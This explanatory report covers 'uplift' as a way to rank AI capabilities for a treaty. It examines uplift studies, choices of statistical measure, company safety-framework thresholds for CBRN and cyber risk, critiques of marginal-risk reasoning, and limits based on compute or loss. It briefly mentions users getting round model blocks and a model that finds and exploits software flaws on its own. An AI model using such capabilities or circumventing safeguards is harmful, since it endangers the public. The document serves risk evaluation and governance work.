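# Ranking AI capabilities by uplift: how much AI adds to what people can already do

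## What uplift means and how it could rank AI capabilities

In AI safety, uplift is how much access to an AI system changes what a person or group can achieve. If one amateur in ten can finish a task with a search engine and a library, and three in ten can finish it when they also have a chatbot, the uplift is 20 percentage points. The term comes up mostly in discussions of misuse, especially misuse involving cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A more ambitious proposal would use uplift to sort AI capabilities into tiers of danger and write those tiers into an international treaty, with heavier duties for the more dangerous tiers.

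Definitions of uplift differ in scope. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want researchers to measure how much a model adds to the harm people can do, not only whether it ever produces dangerous content. They define uplift as whatever a determined user gains over open documents, search engines and ordinary software. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, define it more narrowly, as the increase in a non-expert's ability to plan or carry out a high-consequence CBRN attack, relative to public tools alone.

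*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the word "uplift" presupposes improvement, while access to an AI system may leave people no better off, or worse. Uplift can therefore be zero or negative. Statisticians have a neutral term, "treatment effect". In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call "uplift" a misnomer but keep it because people who work on AI policy have settled on it.

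### Why a high test score need not mean uplift

Raw capability is what a model can do on a test, regardless of what people could already do without the model. The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Benchmarks are cheap and repeatable, but they don't involve a person using the model to get something done, so they cannot measure uplift directly.

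A model can score well and still add nothing if people could already get the same knowledge elsewhere. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 questions on industrial chemistry correctly, and a student with the textbook open also gets 95. The model's raw capability is high, but it gives that student no uplift unless speed matters. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to open-weight models, which anyone can download: a new one adds minimal risk if it only replicates what is already cheap and accessible. According to the same paper, most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically.

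The added risk is called marginal risk. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) defined it for open models as the extra risk of misuse beyond that from closed models or older technology such as web search. Absolute risk is the total, which can be much larger than the marginal risk. For example, a poison that library books describe may pose a serious absolute risk, while a chatbot's description of it adds almost none.

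People may also fail to get useful information from a model that can provide it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. Some used one of three large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The others used what they normally would at home, mostly web search. Working alone from the full descriptions, the three models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than people without them. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 the user's first message left out needed information. The models often mentioned a relevant condition, but users then dropped it from their final answer.

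Those models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old, and newer ones may be better at getting the missing details from people. AI can also provide uplift in medicine. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 participants, students with an LLM picked the right diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for students without one. Benchmarks would not have predicted either result well. Bean and colleagues compared exam-style scores with how people fared using each model and found the two largely uncorrelated.

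Weapons research shows a similar gap. Gupta and colleagues had people with a little scientific training write attack plans, some with a model and some with only a search engine. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which had been written with a model. By one measure, expert-level instructions appeared across the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) domains, but the team confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain.

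### Control groups and baselines

An experiment of this sort is a human uplift study. It compares people who have AI access with similar people who do not, usually assigning them at random so that the keener or more skilled participants cannot all choose the AI. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the common version, in which one group has the internet and a model, the control group has only the internet, and experts rate what each group produces. Vaccaro and colleagues would add a third condition, in which the AI does the task alone, to check whether the human contributed anything or just passed along the model's answer.

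Paskov and colleagues use "control" for the comparison group inside one study and "baseline" for the reference point that lets anyone compare results across studies or over time, though people often use the two words interchangeably. The distinction matters because control groups vary so much. Bean and colleagues let their control group use anything they liked. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, blocked every known AI tool for their control group, along with email and messaging, and let them read online forums but not post. A finding of "no uplift" therefore means something different in each study. Someone ranking a 2026 model must also decide whether to compare it with a world without chatbots or one where last year's models are free to all, and that choice can change the answer completely.

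*Principles and Guidelines* warns of a third usage, in which "baseline" means a measurement of the same people before they get the AI. Such a measurement cannot replace a control group, because people also improve with practice.

Even with a control group, researchers need to define "what a person can achieve". *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that the meaning of uplift should follow from an explicit risk model that specifies who the actor is, what they want and what resources they have. For a lone amateur with poor equipment, uplift might mean finishing a procedure at all. That would be a poor measure for a well-funded laboratory, where time saved might be a better one.

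### Treaty schedules, and why AI does not fit them easily

A schedule is a list of controlled items attached to a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons, has three, each with its own obligations. Under the guidelines in the *Annex on Chemicals*, published by the OPCW, which implements the treaty, a chemical's schedule depends on its danger and its legitimate uses. Schedule 1 is for chemicals that have a history as weapons or a high potential for that use, and that have little or no permitted use. Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities for permitted purposes. Schedule 3 is for chemicals that also pose a risk, or have served as weapons, but that industry may make in bulk. For example, India's national authority, the NACWC, asks for declarations from plants that produce, process or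 consume Schedule 2 chemicals in its *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*. For Schedule 3, the British authority, UKNA, asks for a yearly advance declaration from sites that will produce more than 30 tonnes, according to its *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025). The schedules identify the chemicals to which the treaty's verification measures apply, but do not define what a chemical weapon is.

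The Convention looks like a promising model for AI, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends it because many precursor chemicals and chemical plants also have civilian uses. But its listing guidelines would be hard to copy. They work because chemicals differ in how much peaceful use they have, and a few have practically none, whereas AI capabilities hardly differ in this way. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes general-purpose AI as able to do a wide variety of tasks and already useful in healthcare, scientific research and education. An ASIS International article on the report's findings notes that systems that troubleshoot experiments and design proteins can speed up the discovery of medicines, but can also help someone build a biological weapon. If negotiators applied the Convention's guidelines to AI, Schedule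 1, for capabilities with "little or no" legitimate use, would be nearly empty, and almost everything would land in Schedule 3, for capabilities that legitimate users rely on in bulk.

Uplift is meant to avoid this by ranking a capability on how much the AI adds to what people could already do towards a particular harm, rather than on how useful the capability is. A model that explains textbook virology to millions of students would sit in a low tier, because the textbook explains it too. The top tier would include a model that let amateurs do what only trained virologists could do before, even if the same skill might help many patients. The drawback is that the ranking ignores legitimate use, so negotiators would still have to decide what duties to put on a top-tier capability that hospitals depend on.

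They would also need a number. One developer's safety framework sets its threshold at "material uplift", and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes the framework for not specifying how much uplift is material.

### Two formulas that give opposite rankings

There are two obvious ways to turn a pair of success rates into one figure:

risk ratio = success rate with AI ÷ success rate without AI

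percentage-point difference = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

Take three invented capabilities.

| Capability | Without AI | With AI | Risk ratio | Percentage-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 1.25 | 10 |
| B | 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 |
| C | 0.01% | 0.1% | 10 | 0.09 |

The order is C, B, A by risk ratio and A, B, C by percentage-point difference. If 10,000 people attempted each task, AI would add 1,000 successes for A, 400 for B and nine for C. Ranking by uplift therefore requires choosing a measure first.

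In real data, too, the ranking can depend on whether uplift is measured as a ratio or a difference. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, with and without AI, on eight sets of computer-based problems. With AI, the average score on a virology test rose from 0.051 to 0.277, which is 5.4 times as high and a gain of about 23 points. On a coding task it rose from 0.167 to 0.778, which is only 4.7 times as high but a much larger gain of 61 points.

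Vaccaro and colleagues favour the ratio. It has no units, so in their view it allows comparison between studies that score performance differently. They offer a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about, a cut-off that B and C would meet but A would not. Their argument works for success rates but is weaker for quality scores, which they also include, because a ratio depends on where the scale starts. On a scale that starts at 0, a rise from 2 to 4 is a doubling. If the same scale were renumbered to start at 1, the rise would be from 3 to 5, or 1.67 times.

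Ratios are also unreliable when unaided success is rare. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a flag for a wholly new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. But a small control group can record no successes even when some people can succeed unaided. On one case in the rheumatology trial, 85.3% of the students with AI found the diagnosis and none of the 34 without it did. Zero out of 34 is compatible with a true rate of about 8%, and rheumatologists make that diagnosis without AI. When there are only a few successes, the ratio is finite but very imprecise. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 4 of 77 novices with AI completed the core series of tasks, against 5 of 76 without. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI greatly reducing the success rate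 or more than doubling it. For a capability like C, where one unaided attempt in 10,000 succeeds, a trial of that size would almost certainly record no unaided successes.

A third measure, the odds ratio, is easily mistaken for a risk ratio. It compares the odds of success with and without AI, where the odds are the success rate divided by the failure rate. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and a little over 17% with it, a risk ratio of roughly 3.4. The gap between the two ratios widens as success becomes more common. The rheumatology trial reported an adjusted odds ratio of 7.0, although its success rates of 77.5% with AI and 32.4% without give a risk ratio of only 2.4. If a treaty set a threshold of "fivefold uplift" without naming the measure, that result would exceed the threshold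 as an odds ratio but fall below it as a risk ratio.

The percentage-point difference is more stable when successes are few, but it makes C look negligible, even though C might be the most dangerous capability if each success caused a pandemic. Neither measure gives expected harm, which also depends on how many people try and how bad success would be. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) estimates how many people would try from how long an attack would take and how much time people are willing to spend on it.

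The choice of formula is a technical matter that negotiators could settle by agreement, but five other disputes are more fundamental. The first is whether the baseline should stay fixed or move as AI spreads. The second is whose uplift counts, since help that transforms a novice's chances may be of little use to an expert, and vice versa. The third is whether human uplift studies can measure uplift reliably while models change every few months. The fourth is whether a given amount of uplift can mean the same in biology as in hacking, or mean anything when an AI system acts on its own rather than helping a person. The fifth is whether uplift is a suitable measure for a treaty, whose parties must be able to agree on what is in each tier and check that the others are complying.

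## The case for ranking by uplift

Much of the case for uplift comes from a dispute over whether developers should let anyone download their models. Some researchers had shown that open models could give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Others pointed out that the same information was on the internet. Both claims were true, but neither showed whether the models made anyone more dangerous. Kapoor and colleagues proposed a way to find out. Their team of 25 included people at Meta and Hugging Face, which have an interest in open models, but the method can produce evidence against open models as well as for them.

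### Six steps to an estimate of marginal risk

The method comes from threat modelling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system and how. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to fake sexual images made of real people without their consent.

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. For fake sexual images, the culprits are individuals and online groups who target public figures or people they know.
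2. Estimate the existing risk, without open models. People have long used Photoshop for this purpose, and simpler face-swapping tools became popular in the decade before 2024. With a single bot on the messaging service Telegram, users made more than 100,000 sexualized images of women.
3. List the existing defences. Social media platforms can remove the images, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates the removal of known ones across platforms.
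4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Users can fine-tune an open model, meaning train it further, to produce images of a particular person. Once someone shares the tuned model, people without technical skill find it much easier to use than Photoshop. Developers of closed models can block such requests, whereas users of open models can easily get round a block. Several real incidents had already happened.
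5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Some image models run on an iPhone, so stopping their spread is not generally feasible. Authorities and platforms could still go after models that someone has tuned for this purpose, and after the images themselves, although anonymous and encrypted channels make that harder.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. One assumption here is that people will go on misusing the models that are already out, whatever safeguards later ones have.

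Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk, meaning the additional risk, was considerable and that good defences would be hard to find.

They reached the opposite conclusion about using open models to search software automatically for security flaws. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use them too, and the team knew of no evidence that malicious users had done it successfully with open models. But under the sixth step, they recorded an assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. That assumption now looks doubtful. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, the company's Astra model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra is not an open model, so it does not overturn a 2024 finding about open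 ones, but an assessment that finds low marginal risk needs to be repeated as models improve.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies, each on a different misuse, against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Every study named a threat, at least in part. The four on cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons and spear-phishing (fraudulent messages that target a particular victim) gave no evidence of marginal risk. The biological weapons study also left out the existing risk, the ease of defence and its assumptions.

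Such gaps matter because a model may write persuasive phishing emails in an experiment, yet spam filters may stop those emails just as they stop ones written by people. Kapoor and colleagues considered the incomplete studies insufficient by themselves to show that open models had made society less safe, but did not call them wrong. They also thought the debate had become so contentious because researchers had covered different steps and made different assumptions.

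### Why count only what AI adds

The simplest argument is that a restriction on AI can only prevent harm that depends on AI. Suppose that N people attempt an attack, that each success does an amount of harm H, and that the success rate is p₀ without AI and p₁ with it. The expected harm is N × p₀ × H without AI and N × p₁ × H with it. A restriction that worked perfectly would therefore prevent

N × (p₁ − p₀) × H.

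Suppose 1,000 people attempt an attack. If 3% would succeed with or without AI, restricting AI prevents no successful attacks, even if all 1,000 would have used it. If AI raises the success rate to 9%, the restriction prevents 60 of 90 successful attacks. A regulator who looked only at the total number of successful attacks with AI would credit the restriction with preventing all 90, and might choose it over a measure that would prevent more than 60, such as tighter control of materials.

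The formula leaves out the possibility that AI leads more people to try, for instance by making an attack cheaper, without improving anyone's odds. If 2,000 people tried instead of 1,000 and 3% still succeeded, there would be 30 more successful attacks, and a study of success rates would miss them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, allows for this by counting an outcome as "net new" if older tools would not let the same kind of attacker achieve it at the same scale and cost.

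Uplift also separates hazardous capabilities from merely impressive ones. A model could answer virology questions better than any professor and still not enable an attack by someone who lacks materials or laboratory skill. Kapoor and colleagues note that access to information may not be a major barrier to a biological attack. To measure uplift, evaluators have to work out what obstacle stops people and whether AI removes it.

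Another argument is that the difference AI makes is easier to estimate than the total probability of a catastrophe, because there is no long record of AI-assisted catastrophes to count. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, contrasts AI with nuclear engineering, where analysts can often calculate risks from records of how frequently components fail. AI developers rely mostly on qualitative estimates, and the numbers they do have often come from experts.

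Measuring how much AI multiplies a risk takes less information than estimating the risk itself. Suppose an attack requires planning, materials, production and release, and its overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If AI triples the chance of success at planning and changes nothing else, it triples the overall chance, whatever the other three numbers are. Researchers could measure that tripling in an experiment without knowing how hard the materials are to get, because the other numbers cancel in the ratio. They would still have to estimate those numbers to know whether AI had tripled a risk of one in a thousand or one in a billion. This method works best for comparing two models on the same kind of attack.

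Finally, restrictions hinder useful work, and society gains little from them when the capability is already widespread. Kapoor and colleagues give several examples from science. Researchers need a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for some work on security, safety and how models work internally. When companies retire closed models, other scientists can no longer reproduce studies that used them. Safety filters can also obstruct research, so one team that wanted to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech, used models without them. Outside science, a hospital or bank can run an open model on its own computers instead of sending confidential data to another company. Few of these users could build a replacement, since training the Llama 2 series of open models would have cost about $6 million at early-2024 prices.

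The argument that ranking by uplift avoids unnecessary restrictions is weaker than the others. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method provides no way to weigh benefits against marginal risk and covers only known kinds of misuse. An unnecessary restriction is also easier to correct than a harmful release, because a developer can lift a restriction but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that later fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections, so a comparison on the day of release is not enough to determine how much harm will follow. The paper recommends explicit triggers for further evaluation and reserves the most intensive checks, including outside audits and continuous monitoring, for open models that exceed the best closed ones. This already ranks releases by marginal risk, since those that go further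 beyond what people have receive more scrutiny.

### How companies decide which hazards to include

Leading developers use uplift in their safety frameworks, the policies that set out which dangerous capabilities would make them add safeguards or stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a policy and identifies capability thresholds as a common element.

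The Frontier Model Forum considers these frameworks most valuable for hazards with four features. The harm could be severe and large in scale, there is a credible path to it, and it could be immediate or irreversible. The fourth feature is "heightened marginal risk", which means that the model adds risk beyond what existing tools such as search engines already pose. For example, it might let people with little skill build chemical weapons that only well-resourced states could build before, or create an entirely new kind of risk.

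The Forum sets this condition because the frameworks are an extra layer on top of ordinary risk management. They can require a company to delay a model or halt its development, and the Forum thinks companies should reserve such measures for extreme risks that ordinary methods may not handle. Every hazard on the list is a burden on the Forum's members, so they have an interest in keeping it short. Even so, the Forum would include unlikely scenarios if the harm could be catastrophic.

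OpenAI has a similar list of five criteria and says Meta's framework partly informed it. Besides being net new, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas met the criteria in the 2025 version: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

OpenAI left nuclear weapons off its main list and put them in a category for further research, although few weapons are more destructive. A companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, cites physical barriers, such as access to fissile material, that a chatbot's advice would not remove. OpenAI also says that it cannot fully study the subject outside a classified setting, so its choice is based partly on a lack of knowledge as well as on a finding of low uplift.

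### What the existing tiers say

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which also call for different protections.

| Threshold | Who gets help | To do what | How much help |
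|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | "Meaningful" assistance beyond older tools |
| OpenAI, Critical, biology and chemistry | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Develop a highly dangerous new threat or, for a model working alone, produce a new or regulated biological one | Enough to make it possible |
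| OpenAI, High, cybersecurity | Nobody in particular | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Enough to remove existing bottlenecks |
| OpenAI, Critical, cybersecurity | Nobody, or someone who supplies only a broad goal | Exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carry out new kinds of attack | No comparison |
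| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could cause a catastrophe | "Significantly help" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Design and deploy new weapons with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Enough to replace a world-leading specialist |

The two companies' lower thresholds for biology and chemistry are similar, since both concern people with basic technical training and weapons of a known kind, but their upper thresholds differ. OpenAI's Critical level covers any expert whom the model enables to develop a new threat. A model crosses Anthropic's upper threshold, which Anthropic (2026) revised in May, when it can substitute for scarce human expertise, not just help those who have it. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading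 programmes, which would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists. A model that enabled one of those specialists to design a new weapon could therefore reach OpenAI's Critical level without crossing Anthropic's threshold.

OpenAI defines its Critical level for cybersecurity by what a model can do by itself. It considers uplift only earlier, when it decides whether cyberattacks belong on its list of risks. Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at the Critical level, so the company first used its top tier on the basis of raw capability.

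The levels have affected what OpenAI does. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) reports that the company had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run of that kind on hold. The company cited early evidence that Astra might be Critical and a separate security incident involving Hugging Face. It also plans to revise the *Preparedness Framework*.

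OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, turns the levels into three tiers. For CBRN weapons, Tier 1 covers models that give minimal advantage over search engines, or minor uplift to experts. Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the wording of High and Critical. For cybersecurity, a Tier 2 model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", a group the *Preparedness Framework* doesn't mention. OpenAI both writes the tiers and decides which models belong in them.

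Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines a "critical capability level" as one at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company identifies the main ways a model could lead to such harm and sets the level at the minimum capabilities the model would need. The general definition does not specify what the risk is heightened relative to. In an April 2026 update to its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) added lower "tracked capability levels". According to a commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these lead to proportionate assessment and safeguards when a risk is significant but not yet critical.

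When the Frontier Model Forum surveyed them, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had policies that explicitly compared a model with existing tools. Microsoft considered a model's "marginal capability uplift" over available tools and information. Amazon looked for "material" uplift beyond public research and existing tools. Meta focused on "net new" outcomes, which people could not achieve with existing tools, including other companies' models. Taken literally, Meta's test is the hardest to meet, because a model could make a known attack much easier without making any new outcome possible. Meta has since updated its policy, and its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* identifies specific catastrophic outcomes and the scenarios that might lead to them, in chemistry and biology, cybersecurity, and loss of control over AI.

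The Forum found that developers' work on CBRN weapons risks focuses mainly on people with few resources, who might gain capabilities that only a few well-resourced actors had before.

### How much uplift is "meaningful"?

Almost no policy states a number for "meaningful", "significant" or "material" uplift, though companies do put numbers on harm. In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's definition includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic has a numerical test for AI that speeds up AI research, which a model can meet by helping to double the pace of progress. But if a model raised novices' chance of making a weapon from 1% to 2%, neither company's wording would settle whether the model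 had crossed the threshold.

The companies reply that somebody has to use judgement. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It therefore recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety, without prescribing how. It admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and would prefer outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate.

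OpenAI does set numerical cut-offs, but for proxy tests, which are cheaper substitutes for measuring the risk itself. A low score can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has. OpenAI then considers other evidence, such as experts' attempts to misuse the model, and makes what it calls a "holistic judgment". When it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it sometimes treated the model as if it had.

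The reply is partly convincing. A numerical threshold would mean little without a specified task, group of participants and measure, and a threefold gain in writing plans does not imply the same gain in carrying them out. A fixed threshold would also tempt developers to choose tests on which their models fell just below it. But vague wording gives even more leeway to a developer that wants to release a model, and the developer usually interprets that wording.

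Some thresholds avoid the problem by comparing AI with human help. Anthropic's upper threshold refers to a specialist the AI could replace. OpenAI sets its High level for self-improving AI at the equivalent of giving each OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Researchers could test such claims by giving one group the AI and another a human helper. They would still have to decide how good the helper should be, but that is easier to discuss than what counts as "meaningful".

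The Chemical Weapons Convention's guidelines for listing chemicals also depend on judgement, with phrases such as "significant risk". But negotiators used that judgement to draw up lists of named chemicals, so an inspector at a plant can check for those chemicals without reassessing their danger. With AI, someone would have to make the judgement for each new model.

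## The case for ranking by total danger, raw capability or computing power

Estimating the uplift from every new model takes time and depends heavily on the evaluator's judgment, and some critics think uplift is the wrong thing to measure. They would rank AI by the total danger it poses, by what a model can do on tests, or by how much computing power its developer used to train it.

### Total danger

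David Scott Krueger, an AI researcher, criticizes the idea of marginal risk in a post on the online forum LessWrong. He says developers who use this idea ask how much worse one more dangerous AI system would make things, given that others are already building them. Krueger compares such a developer to a laboratory that works on dangerous pathogens with security so poor that it has a 1% chance of causing a pandemic every month. The laboratory's conduct would still be unacceptable if its managers learned that another laboratory was equally careless.

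Regulators in other industries usually look at total danger. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most mature safety-critical industries consider how likely and how severe a harm is, before and after safeguards, and compare the result with criteria they set in advance. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, cite the US nuclear regulator's goal of keeping the yearly probability of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000. Whether a reactor meets that goal does not depend on how safe other reactors are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* similarly asks AI developers to state the maximum risk they will accept, with a safety margin because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly.

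Krueger originally assumed that with three to ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk would be between a third and a tenth of the total. That would still be far too much if the total were a sizeable chance of human extinction. A commenter replied that the marginal risk can be much smaller. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI system capable of killing everyone. The first to succeed has a 10% chance of having made its system safe, in which case that system stops anyone else from building an unsafe one. The chance of catastrophe is then the chance that at least one developer succeeds, multiplied by 90%.

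| Number of developers | Chance that at least one succeeds | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

Each of the three developers could truthfully say that quitting alone would reduce the risk by only 2.88 percentage points. These three reductions add up to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the total risk. Most of the danger isn't counted in any developer's margin, because if any one developer quit, the other two would carry on. The commenter did not offer this as a defence of the developers, and agreed with Krueger that marginal reasoning ignores the possibility of coordination. Krueger accepted the correction and added that margins may also be small because developers use similar technology, so if one system turns out to be unsafe, the others probably will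 too.

A company deciding whether to quit may have some reason to consider its own marginal contribution. Governments negotiating a treaty have much less reason to, because a treaty binds many developers at once. A treaty that stopped all three developers would remove the full 89.28 points. Krueger similarly argues that if ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, it rises by about 10%, even though each company's share might look tolerable. A baseline that was updated with every release could hide that rise.

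An advocate of uplift can accept all this and still subtract a baseline. A treaty's effect is the danger without it minus the danger with it. For misuse, that means comparing what attackers could do with all the AI models the treaty covers and what they could do with none of them. Measuring the risk each developer adds also works well enough when risks are small and independent. If each of three developers had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 2.97%, and the third developer would add 0.98 percentage points, almost exactly a third of the total.

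Ranking by total danger is also hard, because nobody has the records to replace the commenter's invented 80% and 10% with real estimates. It would put nuclear weapons near the top, although OpenAI left them off its main list. Krueger's argument is a good reason not to measure uplift one developer at a time, but it doesn't show that a treaty should ignore what people can do without AI.

### Raw capability

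Developers can easily repeat tests of the model alone whenever they change something. By contrast, Hong and colleagues needed 153 novices for their laboratory trial, and their results, published in 2026, concern models from mid-2025. Developers can also test a model before release, or partway through training, before it has helped any outsider. If a model can carry out an attack by itself, there may be no person whose uplift could be measured.

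Evaluators can use low scores for screening, as OpenAI does with its proxy tests, if they are good at elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes to the wording of a prompt can alter a score considerably. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has warned that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Bengio and colleagues found that developers' safety frameworks differ in how often they require such tests and how much of a buffer they leave below each threshold.

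In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using a measure called pretraining loss to slow down AI development. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. Its pretraining loss is how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so measuring it requires no test questions. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would commit not to cross each limit until they had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan, the chief science officer of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, published Anthropic's loss figures in response to the proposal.

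Pretraining loss can reveal a change quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) thinks OpenAI was largely catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. Even if that is right, a regulator would want to know about the jump, and trials with volunteers would have taken longer to show it.

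But pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns later. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. A limit on loss would therefore encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning. They could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that a developer could build an extremely capable model without using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text poorly and so look weaker than it was. They would still welcome a limit on loss as part of a wider scheme.

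Ordinary tests also have problems. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities AI needs for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

Advocates of ranking by uplift would object that even an accurate test score can overstate how much a model helps people in practice, as in Bean and colleagues' medical study. Tiers based on test scores would therefore restrict some models that help nobody.

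How much that matters depends on who has the burden of proof. The researcher Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous before they can do something as drastic as pausing development. He therefore wants evidence that would persuade almost anyone, such as a randomized trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon, and suggests working backwards from it to more practical tests. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted an AI treaty of their own, would instead make developers show that their models are safe. Under that rule, a developer whose model got a high score would have to pay for the trial or accept the restriction.

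### Computing power

A developer can estimate a model's training compute, the total number of calculations used to train it, before training starts and there is anything to test. Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and large models need so many that people write the totals as powers of ten. More compute tends to produce a more capable model. Governments can also monitor AI chips, because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only one makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits.

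The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has drafted an international agreement to limit computing power (compute). MIRI wants to prevent the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to make it safe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but chose compute because nobody can confidently predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do.

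Acting only after a model is trained might be too late. Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. Once a dangerous model exists, its developer may be unable to prove to other countries that it has deleted every copy.

| Type of training run | What the MIRI draft requires |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | Nothing |
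| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | An advance report with all code and data, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and use of approved techniques only. Officials may monitor the run and pause it. |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from authorized exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

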